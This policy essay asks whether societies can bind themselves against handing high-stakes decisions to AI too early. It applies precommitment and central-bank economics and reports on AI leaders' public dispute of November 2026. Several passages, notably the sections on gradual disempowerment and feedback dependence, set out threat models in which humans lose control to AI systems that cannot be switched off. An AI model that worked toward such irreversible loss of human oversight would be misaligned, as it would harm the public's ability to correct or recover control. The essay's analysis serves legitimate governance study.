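# Can Societies Bind Themselves Against Handing Too Many Decisions to AI?

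## What it means to bind a society against over-delegation

Precommitment means restricting one's future choices because one expects to be tempted later. Governments do it when they give an independent central bank control of interest rates, write a budget limit into a constitution, or sign a treaty against a weapon they may one day want. Similar rules might keep societies from handing high-stakes decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) systems too early. In November 2026, the leaders of some of the largest AI companies quarrelled in public over whether AI should be given such decisions at all.

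The quarrel peaked on 25 November, when the news site Axios published Mills (2026), *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*. Mills described as common inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, the view that humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, or AI far more capable than people. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, so outsiders cannot check how many employees think this way. According to the argument she reported, people ought to drive much less once statistics show that autonomous vehicles are safer than human drivers, and similarly, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone. Mills also cited past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he had said of "life-critical,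 safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over". He had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decide worse.

Rival executives had already taken the other side. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". But in the same post he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improves itself without constraint, as Giella (2026) reported for Newsweek in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a New York Times conference the same month that a gradual handover was a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

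Amodei answered Axios within hours, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Axios stood by its reporting. Amodei thought the report had conflated letting AI govern society, which he too called "a terrible idea", with letting AI complete a particular task. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) lists his examples of such tasks as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. His view of these was mixed. He accepted that some deployments might need to slow down or stop so that people could adapt to job losses, and that using AI to build the next AI might need limits.

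Amodei's distinction is useful, but much of government falls on both sides of it. Deciding who receives a disability benefit or whom to search at a border is a task that software could complete from start to finish. A state that automated enough of these tasks would have moved much of its governing to AI without anyone proposing that AI should govern. A rule should therefore be based on how much of a given decision has moved to AI and the evidence for moving it.

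### Delegation, and when it comes too early

Delegation means giving an AI system the authority to make a decision, or so much influence over it that the responsible person rarely changes the result. It comes in degrees. At the low end, the system gives advice and a person decides. Further along, the system's output takes effect unless someone steps in. At the far end, the system has final authority, and nobody can step in before its decisions take effect.

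Driving shows the whole range. A navigation app suggests a turn, a lane-keeping system steers until the driver takes the wheel, and a driverless taxi carries passengers who cannot take over. Weapons show the same range, with higher stakes. Software may rank possible targets for an officer, fire on a target unless an operator vetoes the strike within seconds, or choose and attack targets with no person involved.

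The second half of the definition is necessary because job titles and manuals can be misleading about who decides. An officer who accepts every target at the top of the list has delegated the choice, even if the manual describes the software as advisory. This is delegation even if he checked each target and agreed, because the outcome still follows the system's output. Whether he was right to delegate is a separate question.

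The word "premature" addresses that separate matter. Premature delegation, or over-delegation, is delegation before the system has met a standard of evidence set in advance, or delegation beyond what people can take back. Suppose a city requires driverless taxis to complete a certain number of test miles with fewer injuries than human drivers cause on the same streets. Admitting the taxis is premature only before they meet that standard, and the people whose argument Mills reported could accept this without conceding anything. The standard has to be set in advance because anyone who picks it after seeing the results can pick one that the system happens to pass.

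The clause about taking back authority covers even systems that pass their tests. On a podcast that TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* covered in early November, Altman described the underlying worry that people might cede control of the future to far more capable systems, on purpose or by accident, and be unable to recover it. The authority has to stay recoverable, even if some acts done under it can't be undone. A hospital can suspend a surgeon whose error is permanent. A city can revoke a driverless taxi permit in an afternoon, provided enough residents still know how to drive. But an army whose rivals all fire at machine speed may be unable to put officers back in charge without losing, and then the delegation has gone too far even if the weapons work exactly as the tests predicted.

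Read literally, the definition makes every delegation premature where nobody has set a standard, even delegation to a spam filter. So it applies only to high-stakes decisions, roughly those that put lives, liberty or the control of institutions at risk. For those decisions, the literal reading seems right. Amodei wrote on 25 November that Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) pointed out that he did not say where the line should fall. According to the company's stock-market filing, Claude made over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. Writing code is far from building a successor alone, so the figure does not show that anyone crossed a line. But a company can delegate a great deal before it says where the line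 is, which is one reason to look closely at the safety policies AI companies publish.

Some readers will find the definition too permissive. If the trouble with rule by AI is that it lacks legitimacy, no accident rate, however low, would make it legitimate. Amodei objected on similar grounds, comparing the question to old arguments about autocracy and holding that faster decisions would not justify giving up self-determination. A society that shares this view can still fit the definition by setting a standard that no system can meet, which amounts to a ban. This is a slightly forced way to describe a moral belief, but it allows bans and conditional rules to be judged by the same test.

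### Ulysses, and why a society is not Ulysses

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses knows that his ship will pass the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, and he wants to hear it. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast and orders them to tighten the ropes if he asks for release. When he hears the song, he signals to them to untie him, but two of the men add more rope and the crew rows on until the song has faded.

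The rope that tied Ulysses to the mast is a commitment device, an arrangement that restricts what someone can do later. For a society, it might be a law, an independent body, a treaty or a deposit that the promiser forfeits by breaking the promise. A commitment is credible when others have good reason to expect that it will hold even when keeping it requires a sacrifice. If Ulysses had only promised the crew that he would steer straight, they should not have believed him, because the plan would no longer have looked best to him once the singing started. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The rope made the plan credible, and so did the wax in the crew's ears, which kept them from hearing the song or his orders. Plugging his own ears too would have been simpler and safer, but he would have missed the song. A society faces much the same choice when it decides whether to ban a use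 of AI or allow it under conditions.

The story fits the AI dispute well because some insiders predict a choice that they do not endorse. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience in October that the industry shares a "silent consensus" that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. He said people hold this view because it seems inevitable to them, whether or not they think it good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI lab who would prefer an outcome other than permanent rule by AI but can see no other once superintelligence exists.

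Binding a society against over-delegation makes sense for people who, like Ulysses, expect to give in to temptation and would rather not. It doesn't help people who welcome handing decisions to AI, or people who are certain that nothing can stop the handover. Ball disputes that certainty. He argued that if someone had described today's systems to adherents of the consensus five or ten years ago, they would have predicted far more joblessness by now. He conceded that he could be wrong, particularly if autonomous AI companies start to outcompete human ones. Amodei described the temptation more strongly in an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) excerpted in January, calling AI "such a glittering prize" that civilization will find it very difficult to restrain it at all.

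The comparison with Ulysses is weaker when applied to a society. Ulysses chose to be tied up, endured it himself and benefited from it. In a society, one group may write the rule, another may live under it and a third may gain from it, so apparent self-restraint may be some people restraining others. It also matters who had a say in whether to develop AI. When Amodei wrote that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI, Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, replied that nobody had voted for the project of replacing people with machines. If Lovely is right, developers are the people who most need binding, and a rule they write for themselves is a poor substitute for one the public writes for them.

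Majorities also change, whereas the man tied to the mast had given the order himself. The voters of 2046 will include many who were children in 2026, and they will probably know more about AI than the people writing rules now. They may fairly ask why an old rule should bind them, and they may have the votes to remove it. Lawmakers can make removal harder. Amodei, for instance, favours new legislation or even a constitutional amendment against domestic AI-powered mass surveillance and propaganda, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. An amendment would provide more entrenchment, which means anything that makes a rule harder to change, but it would also make mistakes harder to correct.

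Unlike Ulysses, whose crew kept him tied to the mast, a society has nobody outside itself to enforce its commitments. Its judges, regulators and auditors are members of it, and those in power appoint and pay many of them. They also face the same temptation to hand decisions to AI as everyone else. Treaty partners come closest to an outside party, but they face that temptation too.

Ulysses knew where the Sirens' island was, but nobody knows as precisely where the dangers of delegating to AI lie, and legislatures move slowly. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares the meeting of AI and political institutions to the scene in *The Lord of the Rings* where two hobbits try to rouse Treebeard, a tree-like creature who needs a whole day to say hello. This slowness is a reason to write rules before the temptation to over-delegate arrives, but also a reason to expect that some of them will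 be designed for the wrong technology. Opponents would then have a legitimate reason to repeal those rules.

### Two kinds of erosion

Commitments can erode formally or in practice. Formal erosion changes the commitment itself, as when a legislature repeals, amends or delays a law or grants an exemption from it, or when a state withdraws from a treaty. Erosion in practice leaves the text unchanged, but officials reinterpret it, stop enforcing it or give routine approval to what they should be examining.

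A law might require a person to approve an AI system's refusal of a disability benefit before it takes effect. Parliament might formally erode that law by exempting small claims. Or the benefits office might give each caseworker three hundred files a day, so that caseworkers approve nearly every refusal. The law would be unchanged, but by the definition above the office would have delegated the decision. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears something like this on the scale of a civilization, which could also happen without any law being repealed. In remarks that Castro quotes, he says his biggest fear is a time, five to twenty years from now, when people no longer understand the finance, politics and science around them, rather than any specific disaster.

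Researchers can count cases of formal erosion because it leaves dated public documents, but erosion in practice goes unnoticed unless somebody visits the office and measures how often the caseworkers say no. A history based on repeals and withdrawals will therefore make commitments look more durable than they were. Escape clauses let a government suspend a rule under stated conditions. A government that suspends a budget limit in a real recession, under a clause written for recessions, has kept its commitment, but if it declares an emergency every year, the commitment has eroded in practice.

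### When a commitment has held

In every case, from central banks to AI laws, a commitment has held only if it survived a moment when those in power wanted to break it and could have tried. They could have tried if some route was open, such as a vote, the appointment of a sympathetic official or an instruction not to enforce the rule. A rule's age alone is not evidence that it held. If a country banned AI judges before any AI could follow a trial, the ban may last for decades only because nobody wants an AI judge. If a government wanted to repeal a rule but the opposition happened to control the chamber, the rule survived because of the election result. The commitment itself held if the government had an ordinary majority but lacked the supermajority that the rule required. The rule must also have survived in practice, not just on paper.

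The test is strict and can miss one kind of success. A commitment may be so strong that nobody attacks it, but from outside it looks the same as one that nobody had a reason to attack. Minutes or memoirs sometimes show that ministers considered a breach and dropped the idea, and then the commitment gets the credit. Without such evidence, it should be classed as "untested" rather than "failed".

By this standard the statements of November 2026 are not yet commitments, since each speaker could abandon them with little consequence. Amodei complained that rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". His demand for credibility is fair, and others can make it of Anthropic. His own proposals on weapons are closer to a testable rule. In June he suggested a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says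 government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. In February he had argued that democracies may eventually need such weapons for their defence if adversaries deploy them first. The two positions are compatible, since one concerns use at home and the other use against foreign enemies, but together they indicate when the ban would be tested. It would be easy to keep while the army owned no such weapons, but hard once the army had bought them for use abroad and a government facing riots had the votes to amend the law.

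## How self-binding works in theory, and why it may fail

A government might lift its ban on autonomous weapons under the visible pressure of a riot, but governments also break promises in calm conditions and with good intentions. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) imagined a government that wants what its citizens want and knows exactly what each of its policies will do. They showed that even this government can do worse by choosing the best policy at each moment, which economists call discretion, than by following a rule. They shared a Nobel prize in 2004, partly for this result, and much of the later research on central banks starts from it.

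### Sensible choices that add up to a bad plan

Kydland and Prescott's simplest example is a flood plain. Suppose society would be better off if nobody built there, but once houses exist, dams and levees are worth their cost. The government announces that it will build no dams. People would live elsewhere if they believed this, but they can see that the government will want to protect any houses already there. So they build on the plain, and army engineers then build the dams. The government chooses correctly at every step and still gets the outcome it wanted to avoid. A law against building on the plain would prevent this.

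Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that policy would invent less. In both cases, people act on what they expect the government to do later. By then the houses and inventions already exist, so a government choosing afresh has no reason to consider how expectations of its choice affected them, though a government choosing in advance would. In Kydland and Prescott's equations, the condition for the best plan contains one term that the condition for the best choice at the time lacks. That term measures how much expected policy changes people's earlier decisions and how much those decisions matter, and the problem disappears if it is zero.

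Expectations about whether a rule on AI will last probably affect what people do now. Suppose a health ministry requires a radiologist to approve every AI reading of a scan, but hospitals expect it to waive the requirement if radiologists become scarce. The hospitals train fewer radiologists, a shortage follows, and the ministry grants the waiver because patients would otherwise wait untreated. Nobody has panicked or acted foolishly. If the hospitals had believed the requirement would stay, they would have kept training radiologists, and the ministry would never have faced the choice.

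### The inflation model

Economists usually study the problem through inflation. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, described a government that tries to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ½aπ² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they signed wage contracts or bought government bonds. The first part is the cost of inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second part is the benefit of surprise inflation. If prices rise faster than workers expected, their labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more of them. Surprise inflation also shrinks the real value of the government's debts. The United States owed about $1 trillion in 1981, so Barro and Gordon reckoned that each extra percentage point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government.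 The numbers a and b weight the cost and the benefit. With a = 1 and b = 2, the model has three outcomes.

| Situation | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment to zero inflation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Discretion | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Surprise breach of the promise | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Under discretion, the government takes expectations as given. At the margin, raising inflation adds π to its loss and subtracts 2, so it keeps raising inflation until π reaches 2. People can work this out, so they expect 2. Inflation then surprises no one, no extra jobs appear, and the loss is ½ × 2² = 2. If the government could bind itself to zero inflation, people would expect zero and the loss would be zero.

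Once people believe the promise and expect zero inflation, a government that switches to 2 has a loss of ½ × 2² − 2 × 2 = −2, which is a gain. Breaking the promise therefore beats keeping it by 2, an amount that Barro and Gordon call the temptation. Even a government that isn't greedy can face it, since in their model the benefits of the surprise can go to the public. But people who understand the temptation will not believe the promise, and the economy ends up at the discretionary outcome, the worst of the three.

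Barro and Gordon then asked whether fear for its reputation could make the government keep its promise. They assumed that after surprise inflation, people expect discretionary inflation for one period and then trust the government again. Breaking the promise gains the government 2 now and loses it 2 in the next period. If the government gives a loss in the next period 90% of the weight of a loss today, the later loss counts as only 1.8, less than the gain, so the promise of zero inflation is not credible. The lowest inflation rate that the government can credibly promise is 2(1 − q)/(1 + q), where q is the weight on the next period. This is about 0.1 for a patient government with q = 0.9, and about 0.7 for an impatient one with q = 0.5.

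These figures depend heavily on how long people stay distrustful. If distrust lasted two periods, the punishment at q = 0.9 would be worth 3.4 and zero inflation would become credible. Reputation also restrains a government only if it will face the same kind of decision again. A government that sets inflation every year can lose trust and suffer for it, but one that gives an AI system irrevocable authority makes that decision once. Reputation is therefore likely to be least effective at preventing the delegations that matter most.

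### Giving the decision to someone less tempted

A government that cannot trust itself to keep inflation low can appoint someone else to set monetary policy. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the background paper to their prize, describes Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 proposal to appoint an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the example above, a banker who gave inflation four times as much weight as the public does would choose an inflation rate of 0.5 instead of 2, and the public's loss would fall from 2 to about 0.13.

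McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, objected that contracts penalising a central bank for inflation do not overcome the government's motive to break its word, but "merely relocate it". A government that was tempted to create surprise inflation will now be tempted to rewrite the contract or not enforce it. The same would be true of an AI regulator. A legislature might create one to resist the industry pressure it expects, then replace the regulator's director when she refuses an important licence.

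Giordani and Spagnolo (2001), in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, replied that political institutions can slow any renegotiation of the arrangement, reduce the gains from renegotiating or prevent it altogether. Their example of a credible arrangement was the European Central Bank. The economists Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini, quoted in Rotondi (2000), *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, made the related point that the institution has to be hard to change only while existing wage contracts last, because a government can't surprise people who have had time to sign new ones. So a constraint may be strong enough even if it would not last forever.

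How large the cost of a change has to be is disputed. Rotondi sets out a model by Henrik Jensen in which the government bears a cost, with weight φ, for altering the central banker's incentives. If the other parameters are chosen, as before, so that inflation without this cost is 2, then inflation with it is 2/(1 + 4φ). A weight of 1 brings inflation down to 0.4 and a weight of 10 to about 0.05, but no finite weight brings it to zero. Jensen also found that if the game repeats, these costs can make the ideal policy harder to sustain, because they soften the punishment for a breach more than they reduce the gain from it. Rotondi answered that Jensen had left out the banker's own reputation, which can restrain the government too. Driffill and Rotondi later concluded, in *Delegation of Monetary Policy*, that more economies can sustain zero inflation with an independent banker than without one.

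McCallum was right that the temptation to break a rule survives when a separate body applies it, but moving the temptation can still help. If a majority can waive a rule in an afternoon but needs two years of public argument to abolish the body that applies it, the body offers real protection. That difference in difficulty is an assumption in the models, though, and still needs to be explained.

### Who enforces the enforcer?

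In *Parchment and Politics*, Levinson (2011) looked for the explanation in constitutions, which powerful people often obey when they would rather not. He began with James Madison, a principal designer of the US Constitution, who thought a list of rights would do little to restrain a majority. Madison wrote to Thomas Jefferson in 1788 that majorities in every state had repeatedly violated such "parchment barriers". He predicted that if a rebellion alarmed both the people and the government, no written prohibition would stop them from suspending habeas corpus, the right to have a court examine one's detention.

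Madison preferred to arrange the government so that people with a reason to defend a right would have the power to do so. In a large republic, for example, so many groups would compete that none could easily take over and oppress the others. Levinson points out that this works only if the arrangement lasts and the people it empowers want to defend the right. Madison never explained why a majority willing to violate a right would respect the arrangement that protected that right.

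Courts alone do not solve this. Suppose a constitution forbids AI systems to sentence defendants, and judges enforce the ban. Someone must then make the government obey the judges, someone else must restrain that enforcer, and so on. Thomas Hobbes concluded in 1651 that a sovereign cannot be bound by law, because whoever can release himself is not bound. Levinson recalls that the Federalist Party tried to entrench itself in the American courts as it left office in 1801. Jefferson's party repealed the law behind the plan, began impeaching Federalist judges, and intimidated the Supreme Court into compliance.

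In Levinson's account, the regress can stop when enough powerful people have their own reasons to keep an arrangement. Coordination is one such reason. Nobody gains by driving alone on the other side of the road, so the rule about which side to use needs little policing. Parties that lose an election may accept the result because the alternative could be civil war, even if they would have preferred another system at the start. A common safety test for medical AI could gain some of this stability once every manufacturer had designed its products around it. A ban on a profitable use of AI would be less stable, since any one firm could gain by breaking it alone.

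Repeated play and reputation can also sustain an arrangement. Parties that expect to take turns in office may protect independent courts or a central bank because each will want that protection when it is in opposition. A party that came to believe AI would keep it in office would have much less reason to continue protecting these institutions.

People also invest in the arrangement they live under. Political parties organise themselves around an electoral system, and advocacy groups that have hired lawyers and learned to win cases defend the power of the courts. These investments lose much of their value if the arrangement changes, so resistance to change tends to grow over time.

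Levinson's remaining mechanism is political feedback, in which a policy creates its own supporters or weakens its opponents. The American tax deduction for mortgage interest has produced a large group of homeowners who will fight for it. Local smoking bans gain support as smokers give up or move away. Tradable pollution permits are less efficient than a carbon tax, but they may last longer because they create businesses that profit from keeping them.

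All four mechanisms would entrench delegation to AI just as readily as they would entrench limits on it. Suppose a benefits office has replaced most of its caseworkers with software. It has paid for the system and redesigned its procedures around it. Other offices send it files in the format the software reads, the vendor lobbies to keep the contract, and the caseworkers who would have objected work elsewhere. Levinson notes that entrenchment can happen by accident and persist without benefiting anybody. Probably the best argument for making rules early is that whichever arrangement comes first starts gaining supporters.

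Levinson also suggests why structures, such as courts and agencies, may outlast substantive rules, such as a ban on a particular act. People judge a structure mainly by the decisions they expect from it, but they cannot predict those decisions well, and they weigh the ones they like against the ones they don't. His example is a university department divided into hostile factions. Members may defer to the appointments committee even when they have the votes to overturn one of its choices, because constant fighting would hurt everyone and each faction expects to win some of the appointments. Similarly, a developer might tolerate an AI licensing board that rejected one of its applications but approved another. A ban on its main product would harm the same developer continuously, giving it a strong reason to keep fighting the ban.

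Levinson presents this as plausible rather than proven. He acknowledges that the mechanisms act on policies as well as structures, and that substantive rules could be bundled too. Even if his argument holds, a society that entrenches a licensing board cannot be sure that the board will say no when it should, since a structure lasts partly because nobody knows what it will decide.

Legal entrenchment cannot replace these supports. In Levinson's view, it is neither necessary nor sufficient for making a rule hard to reverse in practice. The United States greatly expanded federal power and built an administrative state without changing the text of its Constitution. A constitutional clause that reserved certain decisions for people could lose its force in the same way if officials and judges gradually agreed on a looser reading of "decision".

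### Credibility and flexibility

Even a well-supported rule may turn out to be wrong for the circumstances. *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (Lohmann 2003) gives the example of a government that tells its central bank to keep inflation at 2%. Nobody would want the bank to stick to that target during a war or a bank run, so the government lets the bank depart from it when circumstances justify doing so. But an approaching election could also count as such a circumstance. The more exceptions the government allows, the less reason people have to believe the bank will meet the target.

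One way out is to permit an override but attach a penalty to it. The government appoints a strict central banker and keeps the right to overrule or dismiss him, but incurs a penalty whenever it does. Rotondi credits Lohmann's 1992 work with the idea that much of this penalty is fixed, whatever the size of the change. The government leaves the banker alone in ordinary times, but in an extreme emergency the override is worth the penalty. A banker who knows this may give way before the government has to act.

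In the inflation model, a society does better with an escape clause than with a rule without exceptions only if emergencies are severe. Suppose the government incurs a loss of 3 if it breaks its promise of zero inflation. The ordinary temptation is 2, so it keeps the promise. But in one year out of twenty, after people have formed their expectations, an emergency raises the benefit of surprise inflation, b, from 2 to 6. The temptation is ½b², so it jumps to 18, and the government accepts the loss of 3 and sets inflation at 6. People know this sometimes happens, so they expect average inflation of 0.3. Inflation in each ordinary year is then slightly lower than they expected, which causes a loss of 0.6. Over the long run the average loss is −0.09, slightly better than the zero loss from a rule without exceptions. If the emergency raises b only to 4, the average loss is 0.17, and the society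 would have done better with no escape clause.

McCallum denied that credibility and flexibility must conflict. How a central bank responds to a recession need not affect how much money it creates on average, so it could respond without building in extra inflation. A rule could in principle list the right response to each kind of shock in advance. This is reasonable for recessions, which resemble one another, but much harder for AI, because the rule's writers would have to list capabilities and failures that nobody has yet seen. A simple rule would not need such a list, but *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* warns that a rule too simple to accommodate large shocks can do worse than discretion.

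According to Lohmann, an override hurts a government when an audience can notice the breach and punish it. She compares a man who asks a woman over dinner how she would feel about marrying him with a couple who say yes at their wedding in front of their relatives. Only the pair at dinner can later disagree about what was promised. Dismissing a central banker makes front-page news, but few voters know that their central bank tracks a measure of money called M3, so only specialists will notice when it misses its M3 target. A mass audience can vote a government out but recognises only a few excuses, while specialists can judge whether a particular breach was justified.

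Kydland and Prescott had similarly preferred rules so simple that any departure is obvious. Stokey, in *"Rules vs. Discretion" after Twenty-five Years*, likewise argues that reputations break down less often when a policy is easier to monitor. For AI, this favours rules about what outsiders can observe. Voters might well notice if parliament repealed a requirement of human sign-off for prison sentences, but they would hardly notice if judges began to accept every sentence the software proposed. An audience is therefore better at deterring formal changes to a rule than its erosion in practice, unless someone publishes figures on how often people accept the software's proposals.

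### Four reasons for a change of mind

Suppose a country forbids police from arresting anyone on an AI system's decision alone. Six years later the government wants to lift the ban. It may have any of four reasons, and they call for different responses.

- **Panic or impatience.** A terrorist attack has frightened the public, or ministers want quick results before an election. Their priorities have shifted for a time, and they may regret the decision later. This is the case closest to Ulysses and the Sirens.
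- **Time inconsistency.** Nobody's priorities have changed. Police forces expected the ban to end and stopped recruiting detectives, so lifting it has become the best remaining choice.
- **Rivalry.** Neighbouring countries have lifted their bans, and criminals or investors are moving in response. The government would keep the ban if the others did too.
- **New evidence.** Careful trials have shown that the system makes far fewer wrongful arrests than officers do, and that officers can take the authority back if it starts to fail.

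People often call all of these temptation, but a society could cure only the first two by binding itself alone. *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* distinguishes research that attributes the inconsistency to preferences that change over time from Kydland and Prescott's work, which attributes it to the constraints that the government faces. Under rivalry, a country that binds itself while its rivals stay free may only make its position worse, so the natural remedy is a commitment that binds all of them. Formal models of AI races examine when that is possible.

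The people who wrote the ban would have wanted to lift it if they had known what the trials showed, so lifting it in response to new evidence is not giving in to temptation. But a supermajority requirement protects the ban equally whatever the government's reason for lifting it. If lifting the ban takes two thirds of the legislature, just over a third of the members can keep it in place, whether the others are panicking or responding to good evidence. *Constitutional Rules* (Aidt and Giovannoni, 2004) makes the general point that a constitution cannot achieve the best possible result if its rules cannot depend on information about the costs and benefits of a reform.

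The problem is worse for AI than for inflation. According to Levinson, one common argument for constitutional commitment assumes that the earlier decision is better than the later one. That is plausible when the later decision is made during a war scare, but less so for a technology that improves every few months, since later voters will know more about it. Lohmann makes the same point about economics, where new evidence and changes in the economy regularly overturn the models that institutions are based on. She would design institutions on the assumption that the current model may be wrong.

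Delay does better than a supermajority at separating panic from evidence. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress could legislate economic rules that take effect only after two years, except in emergencies. A panic will often have passed by then, but a sound trial result will still hold. However, if an AI system could prevent 500 deaths a year, a two-year delay would mean 1,000 deaths that it could have prevented. Delay also does little about time inconsistency or rivalry, because the detectives will still be missing after two years and the neighbours will still be ahead.

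The obvious alternative is to have the ban end when evidence shows that a system meets a standard set in advance. The definition of premature delegation implies such a rule, which in principle allows the ban to be lifted for the fourth reason but not for the others. In practice, the pressure shifts to whoever judges the evidence. A panicking government will usually claim that the technology has improved, and it may cite trials run by the company selling the system. The question of who enforces the enforcer then narrows to who tests the system and who can dismiss the testers.

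### Binding later majorities

Another objection is that today's voters have no right to bind tomorrow's, however good their reasons. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has argued that a democracy entrenching a right is not like Ulysses. Ulysses knew what he wanted and feared his own weakness, whereas citizens disagree in good faith about what rights people have. Entrenching one answer lets the side that is ahead at the time overrule those who later come to think differently. On this view, a constitutional ban on AI judges would settle an honest disagreement in favour of people who may no longer be alive, rather than protect society from a lapse of reason.

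Jon Elster, whose 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens* did much to popularize the comparison, came to share part of this worry. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he accepted that constitution-makers often aim to bind other people rather than themselves. Levinson, who draws on Elster here, calls it "tricky business" to distinguish a community's legitimate commitment from a power grab by one part of it. For example, a rule that only a human lawyer may represent a client could guard against premature delegation, protect lawyers' incomes, or do both.

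Stephen Holmes, a political theorist, has given the best-known reply. As Levinson summarises it, some limits enable self-government. If a people had to renegotiate how to hold elections before every election, it would never have time to govern. Fixed rules settle such matters and free a majority to act. This argument gives little support to a ban on AI systems that read scans, but it applies fairly directly to a rule that keeps people able to run elections, understand the laws and dismiss those in charge. Later majorities need these abilities to decide anything, including whether to change the rule.

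Levinson further weakens the objection by pointing out that legislatures routinely bind their successors without any special legal device. A farm subsidy that makes a lobby rich enough to defend it may be as hard to repeal as one protected by a supermajority requirement, so it is hard to see why only the second should count as undemocratic. Delegation to AI can bind in the same way. If the voters of 2030 hand over an authority that nobody can recover, they leave the voters of 2050 with less choice than any constitutional ban would, since a large enough majority can at least repeal a ban. Someone who objects to binding later majorities therefore has a reason to support limits on irreversible delegation. This argument does not apply to uses of AI that an office could switch off next year, and Waldron's objection still mostly holds for those.

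## Models of the pressure to hand decisions to AI

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI will lead societies to delegate far more than they can later take back. Societies would have little need to bind themselves if they tended to delegate only what they could take back. In the process the paper describes, people as a whole lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without any AI rebellion or plot. Each AI system may do what its owner asks, and each owner may have a good reason for using it.

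### When institutions stop needing people

Institutions serve people partly because people make them, by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that institutions cannot run without people. A government needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, so it can't neglect all of them for long. This dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has lived in a society without it.

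In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and labour has received about 60% of output for more than a century. Firms mostly make things for people, who have money to spend mainly because firms need their work. If AI did most of that work, wages and households' share of spending would shrink. People might live comfortably on dividends or public payments for some time, but they would have less and less say in what the economy produced. A firm that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to faster rivals. Workers and employers would also stop investing in skills that they expected AI to replace, as the hospitals do when they stop training radiologists because they expect a waiver.

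A state that taxed AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to rentier states, which depend on income from oil or similar sources and can buy the loyalty of their elites without asking much of anyone else. Automation would also remove people who can refuse, such as soldiers, who sometimes decline to fire on a crowd, and officials, who use discretion when they apply a harsh law.

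The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas have always depended on people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and talk to one another could keep such an ideology in circulation regardless of what it did to people.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the economy, the state and voters can do damage as easily as it can correct problems. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both law and public opinion. A well-meant fix can also move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, households regain their purchasing power but now rely for it on a state that no longer depends on them.

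Most of this is argument rather than measurement. The figures for wages and spending show that the economy relies on people today, but not how institutions would behave if that reliance ended. Oil states are the nearest thing to a test, and they don't all fit the argument. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that institutions that are already strong enough can outlast the dependence that helped create them.

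Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that each step from delegation to permanent disempowerment needs its own evidence. People who delegate a decision may still be able to replace the system or revise the arrangement. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list the location of the tipping points as an open question. More than a year later, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) still called for a formal framework to define gradual disempowerment, even within the narrower field of military AI.

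Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem in individuals. For *Who's in Charge?*, they used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for their potential to distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe problem, a potential to distort beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though a change in who gave ratings might explain the rise. Users also rated the conversations with moderate or severe potential more favorably than average. This is some evidence that people are tempted to hand over their judgment, since they seem to like exchanges in which they do so. It is little help in predicting whether a state would stop listening to its citizens,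 and Sharma and colleagues distinguish their subject from the more permanent, structural loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### Dependence that feeds itself

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how an economy could come to depend on AI. A firm first gives AI its emails and paperwork, then whole projects, departments and supply chains. Business speeds up until only more AI can keep pace. Meanwhile, people lose the skills they would need to resume control, and essential services come to rely on the systems, so switching them off becomes as disruptive as shutting down a power grid. Armies adopt AI too, because a force without it would lose to one that had it. Each decision saves time or money. The paper presents this sequence as plausible but provides no data on how far any economy has moved along it.

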